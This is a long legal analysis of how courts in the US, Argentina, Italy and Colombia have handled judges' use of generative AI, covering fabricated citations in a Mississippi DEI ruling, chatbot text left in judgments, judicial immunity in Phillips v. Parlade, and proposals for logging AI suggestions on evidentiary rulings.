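The case concerns H.B. 1193, an April 2025 state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and campaign groups sued, arguing that the law violates their constitutional rights. On 20 July 2025 US District Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that stopped the state from enforcing the law until he could hear the matter properly.

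### Eleven extra plaintiffs

The appeal court later listed the order's mistakes. According to PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a hostile column that quotes the opinion at length, the order named eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint, and cited "declarations" (sworn written statements) from four people who either did not exist or had never taken part in the case. The order also contained false quotations from the statute and claimed that the law had already ended DEI programmes at three colleges, though those programmes were apparently fictitious.

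The state's lawyers asked for a correction on 22 July, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. The next day Wingate replaced the order and took the original off the public docket, the court's official list of filings. The state asked him to restore the original and explain what had happened, but he refused on 1 August. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he relied on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court correct "clerical mistakes" and oversights.

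A clerical mistake is normally a slip such as typing $600,000 for $60,000. Wingate later explained that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the result. That is hard to accept here, because a judge grants an emergency order on the basis of a threatened harm, and the closed programmes were supposed to be harm that the law had already done. The order might have been justified without them, but someone had to explain why.

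The judge explained the order only after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him in October. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Someone then posted an early draft that had not been through the usual reviews. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and said he had taken appropriate action over the clerk's conduct. A second law clerk now reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final version.

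The replacement order also contained an invented case, which posting the wrong draft does not explain. In it, Wingate still cited a 1974 decision called *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which journalists at Mississippi Today searched for and could not find, according to News From The States. His letter to the administrative office does not mention it. By then he had also made the replacement order part of a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order, which he issued in August 2025 and the state appealed. The appeal judges wrote that the *Cousins* problem emerged at oral argument, on 31 August 2026. The false citation had remained in the case even though journalists had spotted it long before the appeal court did.

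### Why the appeal court wanted a different judge

The appeal went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. Before the argument, the three-judge panel told the lawyers to be ready to discuss assigning a new trial judge, "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court" (MyJoyOnline, *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*). Vance and Bose (2026), in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*, report that the state also wanted a new judge. At the hearing, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*).

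Moving a case to another judge is rare. The Fifth Circuit (2024) called it "an extraordinary power" in *M.D. v. Abbott*, a dispute over foster care in Texas, and set out three questions:

1. Would the original judge reasonably be expected to have substantial difficulty in putting aside views that the appeal court has found wrong?
2. Is a new judge advisable to preserve the appearance of justice?
3. Would the change cause waste and duplication out of proportion to the gain in apparent fairness?

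The court also has a shorter test, which is whether an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. It has never chosen between the two tests because they have always led to the same result. The court also considers a judge's rulings alone almost never enough to show bias.

The Texas case involved much more than rulings. The appeal court was reviewing the litigation for the fourth time, and the trial judge had said in a hearing that she would discuss a computer system even though the Fifth Circuit had prohibited it. Wingate had not disobeyed the appeal court, and the panel relied instead on how he had handled his mistakes. He had cut the false facts from the order without explaining why it should stand without them, and the panel thought embarrassment would tempt him to prove that his original view had been right. It added that returning the case to him would lower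 public esteem for the courts, and that a new judge would waste little effort because the opinion already set out the law to apply.

The Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), a post by a law firm that bans generative AI in its own work, says the decision means federal trial judges cannot rely on "AI slop". But in the long passages it quotes, the court condemns Wingate for issuing orders based on fabrications and for failing to explain himself, and does not say that using a generative tool is an error in itself. The same criticism would apply to a judge whose clerk had made up the four witnesses without AI.

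### The legal mistakes

The injunction also had defects unrelated to invented facts. The plaintiffs wanted the court to block the challenged provisions for everyone. For such a First Amendment claim, the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) requires a judge to work out everything the law covers and then compare its constitutional and unconstitutional applications. The plaintiffs win only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

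According to *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026), Wingate skipped this comparison, treating it as a formality that the plaintiffs had satisfied by naming programmes and books that were "arguably on the chopping block". The panel also criticised him for citing only two cases in finding a First Amendment violation, relying on the worries of a couple of parents, and getting the law on injunctions "completely backwards". The injunction would probably have been overturned for these faults even if every party and quotation in the earlier order had been genuine.

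Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, said that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the governing law, apparently to satisfy a policy agenda. The AI remark is partly a joke, but accusing a judge of pursuing a political agenda is much more serious than accusing him of trusting a bad draft. Wingate had admitted to the use of AI in the July order, but nobody has shown that software produced the legal analysis in the August injunction. The text alone can't settle the question, because judges can also produce poor legal analysis without AI.

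Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that an objective observer "might question the impartiality of the proceedings". On 22 October 2026 the panel vacated the injunction and sent the case back, instructing the district's chief judge to assign it to another judge. According to Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), Judge Haynes, the third member of the panel, joined only the last paragraph of the opinion, so two of the three judges endorsed its harshest criticism.

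Much of the burden fell on the parties. Mississippi could not enforce parts of its law for about fifteen months. The plaintiffs lost their protection and must argue for it again before a new judge, although they had several weeks to ask the appeal court for a rehearing. The law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). Wingate was removed from the case but kept his post, as judicial discipline is a separate process.

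### When the draft comes from a lawyer

In Georgia, the invented cases in *Payne v. State* and the Henry County Schools ruling of June 2026 reached the trial judges' orders through lawyers' drafts. The same thing had happened in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), in which a woman wanted to reopen her divorce. The trial judge refused in an order that her former husband's lawyer had apparently prepared and that relied on two nonexistent cases. When she pointed out the fake cases on appeal, the lawyer replied with a brief containing eleven more citations that were either fictitious or irrelevant. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

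The Georgia court could fine the lawyer in *Shahid*, but in Mississippi the draft came from the judge's own staff, so the appeal court could act only on the order and on the judge's role in the case. The same would be true if a judge did the research personally. Dechert reports that an Oklahoma judge told a state investigator that he had used ChatGPT and that an order he drafted contained two citations to nonexistent cases.

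A judge can err by adopting a draft too readily, even if it contains no false statements. The Fifth Circuit dealt with such a case, *SEC v. Hill*, in August 2026, according to a summary on 600 Camp, a blog about that court. A receiver, the person a court appoints to manage disputed assets, had proposed a plan for distributing money, and a lender objected. The trial judge overruled the lender in one paragraph that adopted the receiver's analysis. The appeal court held that the judge had denied the lender due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, by doing so without independently tracing the facts and law. The case did not involve AI, but a judge who adopted a program's analysis of a lender's claim in the same way would be open to the same complaint.

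That reasoning does not carry over easily to objections at trial, where a judge can properly rule in one word and nobody expects a written analysis of hearsay while a witness waits.

### What "sustained" would leave behind

The false statements in Wingate's order were easy to check, because the complaint lists the plaintiffs, the statute's text is available to read, and the docket shows who has filed a declaration. The state's lawyers found the errors in two days without needing to know that anyone had used AI.

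If the judge in the crossroads trial sustains a hearsay objection to the neighbour's shout because the software suggests it, the transcript will show the answer, the objection and the word "sustained". The plaintiff can still argue on appeal that the shout fell under the excited utterance exception, as he could if no software had been involved. But his lawyer cannot find out whether the program misheard the witness or made up a case that narrows the exception, or whether the judge considered the exception at all.

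Often this would not matter, because an appeal court can uphold a correct ruling on evidence for a reason that the trial judge never gave. It matters much more under Rule 403. An appeal court would review the exclusion of the photograph of the injured plaintiff for abuse of discretion. It defers to the judge under that standard because it assumes that the judge weighed the picture's value against its likely effect on the jury. If the judge only followed the AI's recommendation, that assumption is false and the court has no such reason to defer.

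For an appeal to reach what the software did, the court would have to keep at least four things for each ruling.

| What the court would record | What an appeal judge could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The prompt: the live transcript as the software received it, its standing instructions, and any exhibit or summary | Whether it worked from "didn't" when the witness said "did", or lacked earlier testimony |
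| The output, word for word, with the time it appeared | Whether it gave a reason, and whether the reason depended on an invented case |
| The model version, its settings and the date of its legal materials | Whether it used the text of Rule 801 from before the amendment of 1 December 2026, and which other trials could have the same fault |
| Who approved the ruling, and when | Whether the judge ruled before or after seeing the suggestion |

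The output needs storing even if the court has everything else. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and developers retire old versions, so rerunning the prompt two years later might prove nothing. To test whether the fault was systematic, a court would also need a contract requiring the developer to keep the version the court used available until the appeals were over.

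Judges may resist such a log because they do not normally disclose their drafts or their conversations with law clerks. They can fairly argue that they would stop testing ideas if the losing side could see every rough thought. That argument has some force for a long written opinion, but less for a suggestion that a judge reads on the bench and adopts a second later. Wingate's letter, which he wrote only after a senator asked, shows how little outsiders learn without a log. It describes the clerk's use of Perplexity but includes neither the prompt nor the output, so a reader cannot tell whether the software invented the four witnesses or garbled something the clerk had typed.

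The log would also have to be outside the judge's control. Wingate wrote that he had removed the original order so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would cite it in future cases. That is a reasonable worry, but a clear label on the order would have addressed it. The state argued that all parties were entitled to a complete record "for the benefit of the Fifth Circuit's appellate review", according to News From The States. The clerk's office kept a copy, and the order survived as an exhibit to a motion. PJ Media reports that the appeal court thanked the state for supplying a copy. If an AI suggested a ruling on an objection, no party would have a copy to supply, because only the judge would have seen the screen. Federal law requires a verbatim record of what people say in open court, which does not cover text on a judge's monitor, so courts would need a new rule to put that text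 in the record.

If the lawyers saw the log only after the verdict, they could use it to support an appeal, but it would be too late for the jury to hear about the neighbour's shout. Showing both sides the suggestion as it appeared would be better, because the plaintiff's lawyer could answer it before the trial moved on.

The Fifth Circuit's remedy would need adapting too. Assigning a new judge makes sense when the old one might not admit a mistake. If the fault lay in the software, a new judge using the same tool could easily repeat the ruling at the retrial. The appeal court would have to specify which version the new judge must not use, which it could do only if someone had recorded the version used at the first trial.

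## Esquel and Cagliari: two appeal courts divide over chatbot text in a judgment

Outsiders learned how AI had got into the Mississippi order only because a senator asked. In Esquel, a town in Argentine Patagonia, and in Oristano, in Sardinia, AI use was visible because judges signed judgments that still contained part of a chatbot's reply. An appeal court in Esquel annulled the Argentine judgment in October 2025, and one in Cagliari upheld the Sardinian judgment in July 2026. The two countries' courts now differ less than those results suggest, because a higher Argentine court reversed the annulment in March 2026. The Argentine case is directly relevant to objections because the chatbot was used on the part of the judgment that ruled on them.

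### Part IV of the Esquel judgment

On 17 November 2023 someone broke a window of a flat in Esquel and stole 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. A police officer said he recognised Raúl Amelio Payalef in footage from nearby security cameras. Judge Carlos Rogelio Richeri, sitting without a jury, convicted Payalef of robbery in June 2025 and sentenced him to two years and six months in prison.

The defence had objected to the two main pieces of evidence. It said it had never seen formal records of how the police copied the footage. It also challenged an expert's comparison of the footage with photographs of Payalef and his car, arguing that it had lost its chance to attend because it was told the work would take place on 3 January but the report was dated 8 January. Richeri rejected both objections in part IV of his judgment. He reasoned that the defence had shown no harm from the missing records,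 and that reports are often dated after the work starts.

The line "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste:" appeared immediately above part IV of the judgment. Payalef's lawyer had not complained about AI. The local criminal appeal court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, came across the line while checking how Richeri had answered the objections, and annulled the judgment on its own initiative in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025).

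Two months before the conviction, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had adopted rules on generative AI. Its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) let judges use it for drafting and summarising, but require a trained professional to review every output before it enters a case. Users must also protect confidential data, and nobody may delegate a judicial decision to an automated system.

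Judge Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion in Esquel, found several breaches. Richeri had signed the page without noticing the chatbot's sentence, so his supervision had been poor at best. He had not disclosed the tool or his prompt, so the parties and the appeal court could not trace his reasoning. Part IV named people in the case, which suggested that he had given their names to an outside service. Part IV also justified admitting the evidence partly by the weight he gave it later in the judgment, as if he had weighed the evidence before deciding whether he could consider it.

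Estefanía added that Argentina's constitution entitles people to a judge the law appointed in advance, and that a program cannot hold that office. She claimed only that delegation was probable. La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) quotes the court as saying that the pasted text left "too wide a gap" to tell the machine's share from the judge's.

The court ordered a new trial before a different judge and barred the prosecution from showing the camera footage there, because it had failed to play it the first time. Judge Martín Zacchino also noted a mistake unrelated to the leftover line. Part IV of the ruling described the footage as evidence that the prosecution had presented and played at trial, although nobody had played it. A language model without the trial record could easily make that mistake, as could a tired judge. Either way, Richeri had sat through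 the trial and had time to check a written ruling. According to La Nación, he had also worked on a cybercrime team and taught courses on digital evidence, so inexperience with technology explains little.

### The reversal, and what happened to the judge

The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, restored the conviction for the time being in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gives, that how the judge reached them is secret, and that the judge need not account for materials used or discarded along the way. It also held that the AI rules bind judges, but that breaking them does not by itself void a judgment. Voiding a judgment requires substantial damage to a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to a party, and being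 unable to reconstruct how the judge wrote the text proves neither. The court sent the case back to Esquel for different judges to decide the defence's original complaints.

The higher court had a good reason to be strict, because a retrial is a heavy burden to impose over a stray sentence if the underlying ruling was sound. But its decision does not mention the footage that nobody played. That error was in the stated reasons, which the court said an appeal should examine. The new panel may still consider the error, since Payalef's lawyer complained at the first appeal hearing that the prosecution had never shown the footage.

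The Esquel judges had also referred Richeri to the higher court for investigation, and no result seems to be public. Separately, three local lawyers accused him of poor performance before the Council of the Magistracy, which handles complaints against judges. The council shelved their complaint in late November 2026, after its investigator found no basis for removal proceedings or any sanction, according to Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026). It is unclear how far the complaint concerned the chatbot.

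### Cagliari and Italy's 2025 law

The Sardinian judgment, which went against a company in a civil case, still contained the words "Perfect. I'll build you the reasoning paragraph in the style of a judgment", followed by a promise to respect "the approach you want to adopt". L'Unione Sarda's *L'AI indossa la toga* attributes it to the tribunal of Oristano. TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego*, relaying another Italian newspaper, attributes it to a justice of the peace. That is less likely, because appeals from a justice of the peace normally go to a tribunal, not a court of appeal.

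The company's lawyers argued that the judge had plainly abused the technology. Three appeal judges, with Maria Teresa Spano presiding, rejected the challenge. Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza* reports that they thought the use of generative AI in the drafting was obvious, but held that this "does not show that the judge delegated to the algorithm" the interpreting, weighing and deciding that the law reserves to a judge.

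That law is Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general statute on AI. When courts use AI, it reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. Vincenzo Amato, the president of Cagliari's tribunal, told L'Unione Sarda that AI may therefore help with organisation, research and ancillary tasks. Article 15 does not provide that a judgment is void if the judge breaks it, so the appeal court had to work out the consequences itself.

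Italy's judicial council, which governs the country's judges, had set its own conditions in *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025). AI may supply summaries and suggestions for the preparatory stages of a decision, provided that the parties can verify and contest the output and that both sides have the same information. The company in Cagliari learned of the chatbot only from the leftover sentence, so it could not contest the output before the judgment. Punishing a judge for this would be difficult. Sanlorenzo's *La responsabilità disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all'intelligenza artificiale* explains that Italian statute lists the disciplinary offences, and that a breach of ethical rules is one only if the statute makes it so.

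Giampaolo Di Marco, who heads the lawyers' association ANF, called the ruling blatantly contradictory, because Italian courts have penalised lawyers for using AI carelessly. The comparison is imperfect, because the example in La Verità's *Giudice usa l'Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia* is a penalty in Syracuse for citing Supreme Court judgments that an AI had invented, and nobody has reported an invented source in the Oristano judgment. Still, a lawyer who filed a brief containing a chatbot's greeting could hardly expect the same leniency.

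Matteo Pinna, the president of Cagliari's bar association, made a more serious criticism. He told L'Unione Sarda that a judge shows he has understood the case in the written reasons, and that a judge who delegates them will not notice if the argument fails. People often discover that a conclusion is wrong when they try to write down why it is right, so delegating the drafting may affect the decision even when the judge has already made up his mind.

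The company has taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court, according to TVN24. No decision was known by early December 2026.

### A Colombian judge who showed his questions

The Cagliari ruling depends on the difference between getting help from AI and delegating the decision to it. A legal website that La Verità quotes says that asking a system to present more clearly a conclusion the judge has already reached differs from asking it who is right. Colombia's Constitutional Court had drawn a similar distinction two years earlier, in ruling T-323 of 2024.

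*Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) compares that ruling with the Esquel annulment. A mother had sued a health insurer to exempt her autistic son from charges for his therapy. The appeal judge ruled for the boy and ended his judgment with the questions he had asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the rights of autistic children and its answers. The Constitutional Court selected the case for review because of this and asked him to explain. He replied that he had consulted the chatbot only after reaching his decision. The court believed him and found that he had not delegated the decision to it. The court added that a decision is invalid if a human judge has not made their own assessment, and that a chatbot's answers are not a source of law.

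Richeri might have passed the same test. When he announced his verdict orally, before writing his reasons, he told the courtroom that he had dealt with both objections. The word "re-edited" in the leftover line also suggests that an earlier version of part IV existed, though not who wrote it. The Oristano chatbot's statement that it would follow "the approach you want to adopt" similarly suggests that the judge had an approach, but chatbots tend to write that way anyway.

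Giammalva Bonfigli finds both tests weak. The Esquel court caught a careless judge, but a judge who delegated just as much and deleted the phrase would have escaped. Estefanía acknowledged that the court would never have known without the phrase. The Colombian test relies on the judge's word about the order of events. Nobody can check that, and any judge who knows the test can say he decided first.

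He also raises the comparison with law clerks, who draft judgments without anyone claiming that their judges have abandoned the job. He argues that authorship matters less than whether anyone can verify that the judge critically examined the draft. A clerk can at least be identified, disciplined and questioned. For AI he proposes a record of prompts and answers, a duty to check them, notice to the parties, anonymised data, and a signed statement in which the judge adopts the text as his own. The statement would make the judge accountable for the result, though it would not prove that he had checked anything.

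### Who has to prove delegation

| Court | Who had to show what | What counted as proof | Did the use have to harm a party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esquel appeal court, 2025 | In effect the judge, who had left no record to dispel the suspicion | The leftover line, the undisclosed use and the unknown prompt | No |
| Chubut's highest court, 2026 | Whoever wanted the judgment annulled | Defects in the stated reasons, but not a missing record of how the judge wrote them | Yes, or it had to damage a constitutional guarantee |
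| Cagliari appeal court, 2026 | The party appealing | Something more than a trace of AI use | The court found no delegation, so the appeal failed before this point |
| Colombia's Constitutional Court, 2024 | The court asked the judge directly | The judge's own account, with his questions and the answers printed in the judgment | The court found no delegation, so this did not arise |

Chubut's highest court and the Cagliari court both put the burden of proof on the party with the least access to the evidence. The burden is heaviest in Chubut, where the judge may keep the relevant material secret. In practice, that party needs to find something false in the text. Perfil's *Cuando la IA dicta sentencia* reports that an appeal court in the Argentine city of Azul annulled a family court's ruling in 2026 because the ruling rested on false citations. Invented facts also counted heavily against the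 judge in the Fifth Circuit case.

### The same tests on a one-word ruling

Suppose the judge in the crossroads trial reads "hearsay, sustain" on a screen and excludes what the neighbour shouted as the cars collided. The plaintiff loses and later learns about the screen, perhaps from a courtroom video.

The Cagliari judges would probably say the video proves only that the judge used AI. But their reasoning worked because a written judgment has a drafting stage, when a chatbot can help with the wording after the judge has decided. A one-word ruling like "Sustained" needs no drafting, so the screen could only have been helping the judge decide whether the shout fits an exception, whether the neighbour was still excited, and how to rule. Article 15 reserves all of those decisions to the judge. He could still answer that he had already decided and used the screen as a second opinion. An Italian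 court that believed him could reject the appeal, though it would have less reason than the Cagliari court to assume he had decided first.

Chubut's highest court would ask whether the ruling was wrong and whether it harmed the plaintiff. As under the American harmless error rule, the judgment could stand no matter how the judge had used the screen. But the court justified ignoring the Esquel judge's methods by pointing to his stated reasons, and a one-word ruling gives no reasons. Part IV of the Esquel judgment at least gave the defence an argument to attack and a false statement about the footage to find.

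Under the first Esquel decision, the missing record could be enough to annul the whole trial, even if the judge had ruled correctly on the shout. That seems excessive for one objection out of 200, but it would give courts a strong incentive to keep a log of prompts and suggestions.

A Colombian court would ask the judge whether he made up his mind before or after seeing the AI's advice. He could hardly remember that about a four-second ruling from two years earlier. The design in which the judge presses "sustain" or "overrule" before any advice appears would solve this, because the log would show the order.

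A log could also reveal a pattern that no single ruling shows. Under the earlier assumption, the judge alone would get 10 of 200 rulings wrong and the software 4. He would disagree with the software 6 times if he would have made all four of its mistakes himself, and 14 times if their mistakes never coincided. A judge whose rulings matched the software's all 200 times was almost certainly letting it influence him, although the count alone could not show whether it had persuaded him each time or he had stopped thinking about his rulings.

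European law gives some support for looking at how much a tool influenced a decision instead of who signed it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that an automated score can itself count as the decision if the person who formally decides relies heavily on it. Giammalva Bonfigli suggests applying the same idea to judges. A judge who always followed the suggestions on the screen could then be said to have delegated his rulings, even though he announced each one himself. To argue this, a litigant would need the log from the whole trial, which the judge would not have to hand over under the Chubut court's view of secret deliberation.

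## A Nevada lawsuit against a judge accused of leaving a ruling to AI

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer with a family case in Las Vegas, sued the judge herself, whereas the losing sides in Esquel and Cagliari disputed the judgment. He alleged that she had left a ruling entirely to AI and had therefore lost her judicial immunity from damages claims. In August 2026 a federal court dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade* without determining whether she had used AI.

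### A heading in capital letters

According to Yona, in *No Can Sue*, Judge Mari Parlade denied five of Phillips's motions in a single document in August 2023. She called them "frivolous" because a local rule requires every motion to include the heading "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips says his motions had the heading, but not in capitals. He concluded that software had checked the motions and missed the heading, and that the judge had signed the result without looking.

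That is weak evidence of AI use. A language model would normally recognise the heading in either form, but a case-sensitive text search would miss it, and a hurried clerk might too. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, finds no fact in the federal decision to support the claim that Parlade relied on AI at all.

Judge Gloria Navarro, who heard the federal case, decided that Phillips could not sue even if everything he alleged were true, so she did not need to settle whether it was. On 12 August 2026 she dismissed the case with prejudice, which prevents him from filing it again.

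### The four factors

Immunity has two recognised exceptions, and Phillips argued that both applied. He claimed that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" is not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates the whole decision acts in "clear absence of all jurisdiction". Navarro applied a four-factor test to the first argument, and Reason quotes both the test and her reasoning.

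The test is whether the act is a normal judicial function, and Navarro held that issuing a ruling clearly is one. She looked at the kind of act, so how much thought went into the ruling made no difference.

It also asks whether the events took place in the judge's chambers. Phillips had not alleged that they took place anywhere else, and Navarro counted this in Parlade's favour. The factor is hard to apply to AI, because a chatbot probably runs in a company's data centre. But Phillips was complaining about the ruling, which came from the judge's court.

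Another factor is whether the controversy centred on a case pending before the judge, which it did. The last is whether the events arose from a confrontation with the judge in her official capacity. Navarro did not discuss that factor separately, but Phillips dealt with Parlade only as the judge in his case.

The jurisdiction argument failed because Phillips cited no authority for it. The Supreme Court has long distinguished lacking jurisdiction from exceeding it. A judge who handles only wills and estates would lose immunity by trying someone for a crime, but a criminal court judge who convicted someone of a crime that does not exist would still be immune. Parlade had the power to decide family motions, and using a chatbot would not have taken that power away.

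A judge who reads "hearsay, sustain" from a screen and repeats it would easily satisfy this test. But Navarro did not decide whether judges may lawfully delegate their rulings to AI, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out. Her decision also does not bind other courts, and Phillips, who represented himself, offered little legal argument. A better-argued case might fare differently, though Supreme Court precedent makes that unlikely.

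### Why judges are immune, and where it stops

The leading precedent is *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). An Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to speak for the girl, who went into hospital believing she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth after she married, and sued. The Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the judge was immune, because judges normally approve petitions, the mother had approached him as a judge, and no law clearly barred his court from considering the request. If his approval was a judicial act, signing a chatbot's ruling about a heading would seem to be one too.

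The Court justified this harsh rule in *Forrester v. White* (1988) by reasoning that if losing parties could sue judges, judges would be tempted to avoid decisions likely to provoke a suit, and litigants would use damages claims to reopen finished cases. Phillips illustrates the second worry. In its *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada counted his suit as at least his tenth in federal court over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, and he had won none of them. It ordered him to explain why it should not declare him a "vexatious litigant" and restrict his future suits. Phillips (2025), in *Plaintiff’s Response to Order to Show Cause*, accepted the restrictions but asked the court to call him "hyper-litigious" instead. He also argued, fairly, that his claim about AI raised a question no court had decided.

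Forrester was a probation officer who sued an Illinois judge for sex discrimination after he demoted and then dismissed her. The Court held that he did not have absolute immunity, because managing staff is administrative work even when a judge does it.

That distinction matters for courtroom software. A judge who follows the software's recommendation when ruling on an objection is deciding a case. A chief judge who chooses the software, signs the contract and ignores reports that it mishandles excited utterances is acting more like a judge hiring a probation officer. Absolute immunity might not cover the chief judge's conduct, but a claimant would still have to overcome qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violate a clearly established right. No court has clearly established a right to rulings made without AI. If a state's top court introduced the software through a formal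 rule, its judges could claim legislative immunity, which the Supreme Court extended to judicial rule-making in 1980.

### Clerks, arbitrators, the court and the contractor

Courts generally treat law clerks as extensions of their judge, so the clerk who used Perplexity in Mississippi would probably be as immune as Judge Wingate. Staff in the clerk's office have less certain protection, and some courts grant it only for tasks that involve discretion or carry out a judge's order. An employee who forgot to install the December 2026 text of Rule 801 might therefore lack immunity. But immunity can be broad. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney’s AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports that judicial immunity protected New York court officials from claims by a lawyer they had referred for discipline over AI errors in a brief.

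American courts also give arbitrators immunity for their decisions, and extend it to organisations that administer arbitrations. The American Arbitration Association would therefore have a defence if someone sued over its AI Arbitrator, even if its rules did not exclude liability.

The court itself is even harder to sue. State courts usually share the state's sovereign immunity, which blocks most damages claims in federal court unless the state consents or Congress has validly overridden it. Judicial immunity may also protect the court. In *Szymborski v. State of Nevada* (2025), the plaintiff sued Nevada, its courts' administrative office and the court in Las Vegas, among others, under two federal laws against disability discrimination. The Ninth Circuit held that judicial immunity barred the claims, in a short decision that does not count as precedent.

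The contractor running the software has the weakest claim to immunity, because of *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993). A court reporter failed to produce the transcript of Jeffrey Antoine's bank robbery trial, which delayed his appeal for four years. He sued her and the firm that had engaged her, and the Supreme Court unanimously refused them absolute immunity. It held that judges' immunity extends to others when they exercise a similar discretionary judgment, which reporters do not, because their job is to take down every word. The Court also rejected the argument that reporters should be immune because courts could not function without them.

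Live transcription for an AI judge is the same job as court reporting. If a contractor's system recorded "did" when the witness said "didn't", and a wrong ruling followed, the contractor would be in much the same position as Byers & Anderson.

Immunity for the ruling itself is a more difficult question. The contractor could argue that deciding whether the neighbour's shout was an excited utterance is the kind of judgment that immunity exists to protect. The plaintiff would reply that nobody at the company made that judgment. Its staff wrote code, tested it and chose when to update it, long before the witness spoke, and none of that resolves a dispute between two parties. The plaintiff probably has the better argument, because *Antoine* puts the burden of justifying immunity on whoever claims it, and there is no tradition of immunity for software suppliers. Even if the contractor lost immunity,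 the plaintiff would still need a valid legal claim to hold it liable. Whether he could sue the company that built the system is a separate question.

### What a litigant can still get

The simplest remedy is to ask the same judge to reconsider. Phillips could have pointed out his lower-case heading, or refiled his motions with it in capitals. In December 2025 a man suing Elon Musk and Tesla asked a San Francisco court to reconsider a ruling that he said contained errors typical of AI, according to Law360's *Man: Anti-SLAPP Ruling Contains Errors That Are The Hallmark Of AI Use* (2025). Asking a judge to reconsider a ruling on an objection works only if the lawyer speaks up while the witness is still available.

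An appeals court can cancel a judgment and order a new trial or a new ruling. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) reports that in *Payne v. State*, Georgia's justices told the trial judge to rewrite her order without help from either side's lawyers. This addressed both how the bad order was produced and what it said. But an appeal cannot restore the lost time, and someone has to notice the problem. In *How a dog visitation dispute in San Diego turned into a warning*, Figueroa describes an order that gave a woman sole rights to a dog named Kyra based on two cases that were either nonexistent or irrelevant. Her former partner's side discovered this only well into the appeal.

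A litigant who cannot wait for a final judgment can petition a higher court for a writ of mandamus, an emergency order telling a judge to take or stop an action. Federal courts refuse the writ if an ordinary appeal would be adequate, as it usually is for a single ruling on an objection. A possible exception is a ruling that forces a party to reveal a confidential letter from a lawyer, because a later appeal cannot undo the disclosure.

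Mandamus would be much more promising against a plan to let software make all the rulings. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), a Chicago judge with a crowded calendar had sent two antitrust cases to an outside lawyer for trial. The Supreme Court upheld a writ ordering him to take them back, and described what he had done as little less than "an abdication of the judicial function". Phillips made a similar complaint about delegation, but in a suit for damages. A party who learned before trial that a program would rule on objections could cite *La Buy* and ask for a human judge, without seeking money from the judge who planned to use the program. The petition would need accurate citations. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) describes petitioners who, less than 12 hours after receiving an order from the justices, filed a declaration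 citing at least four nonexistent cases.

A disciplinary complaint can lead to a reprimand, suspension or removal, but it does not change the ruling. In Oklahoma, the Council on Judicial Complaints investigates judges, and the most serious cases go to a special court that can remove a judge from office. ABC News' *Oklahoma chief justice recommends removing state judge over corruption allegations* concerns a judge accused of sexual misconduct at the courthouse and favouritism towards a lawyer. By contrast, according to NonDoc's *Legal roundup* (2026), the council found that a judge whose sentence in a juvenile case caused public outrage had stayed within the limits set by the legislature. Disciplinary bodies mostly leave mistakes of law to the appeal courts.

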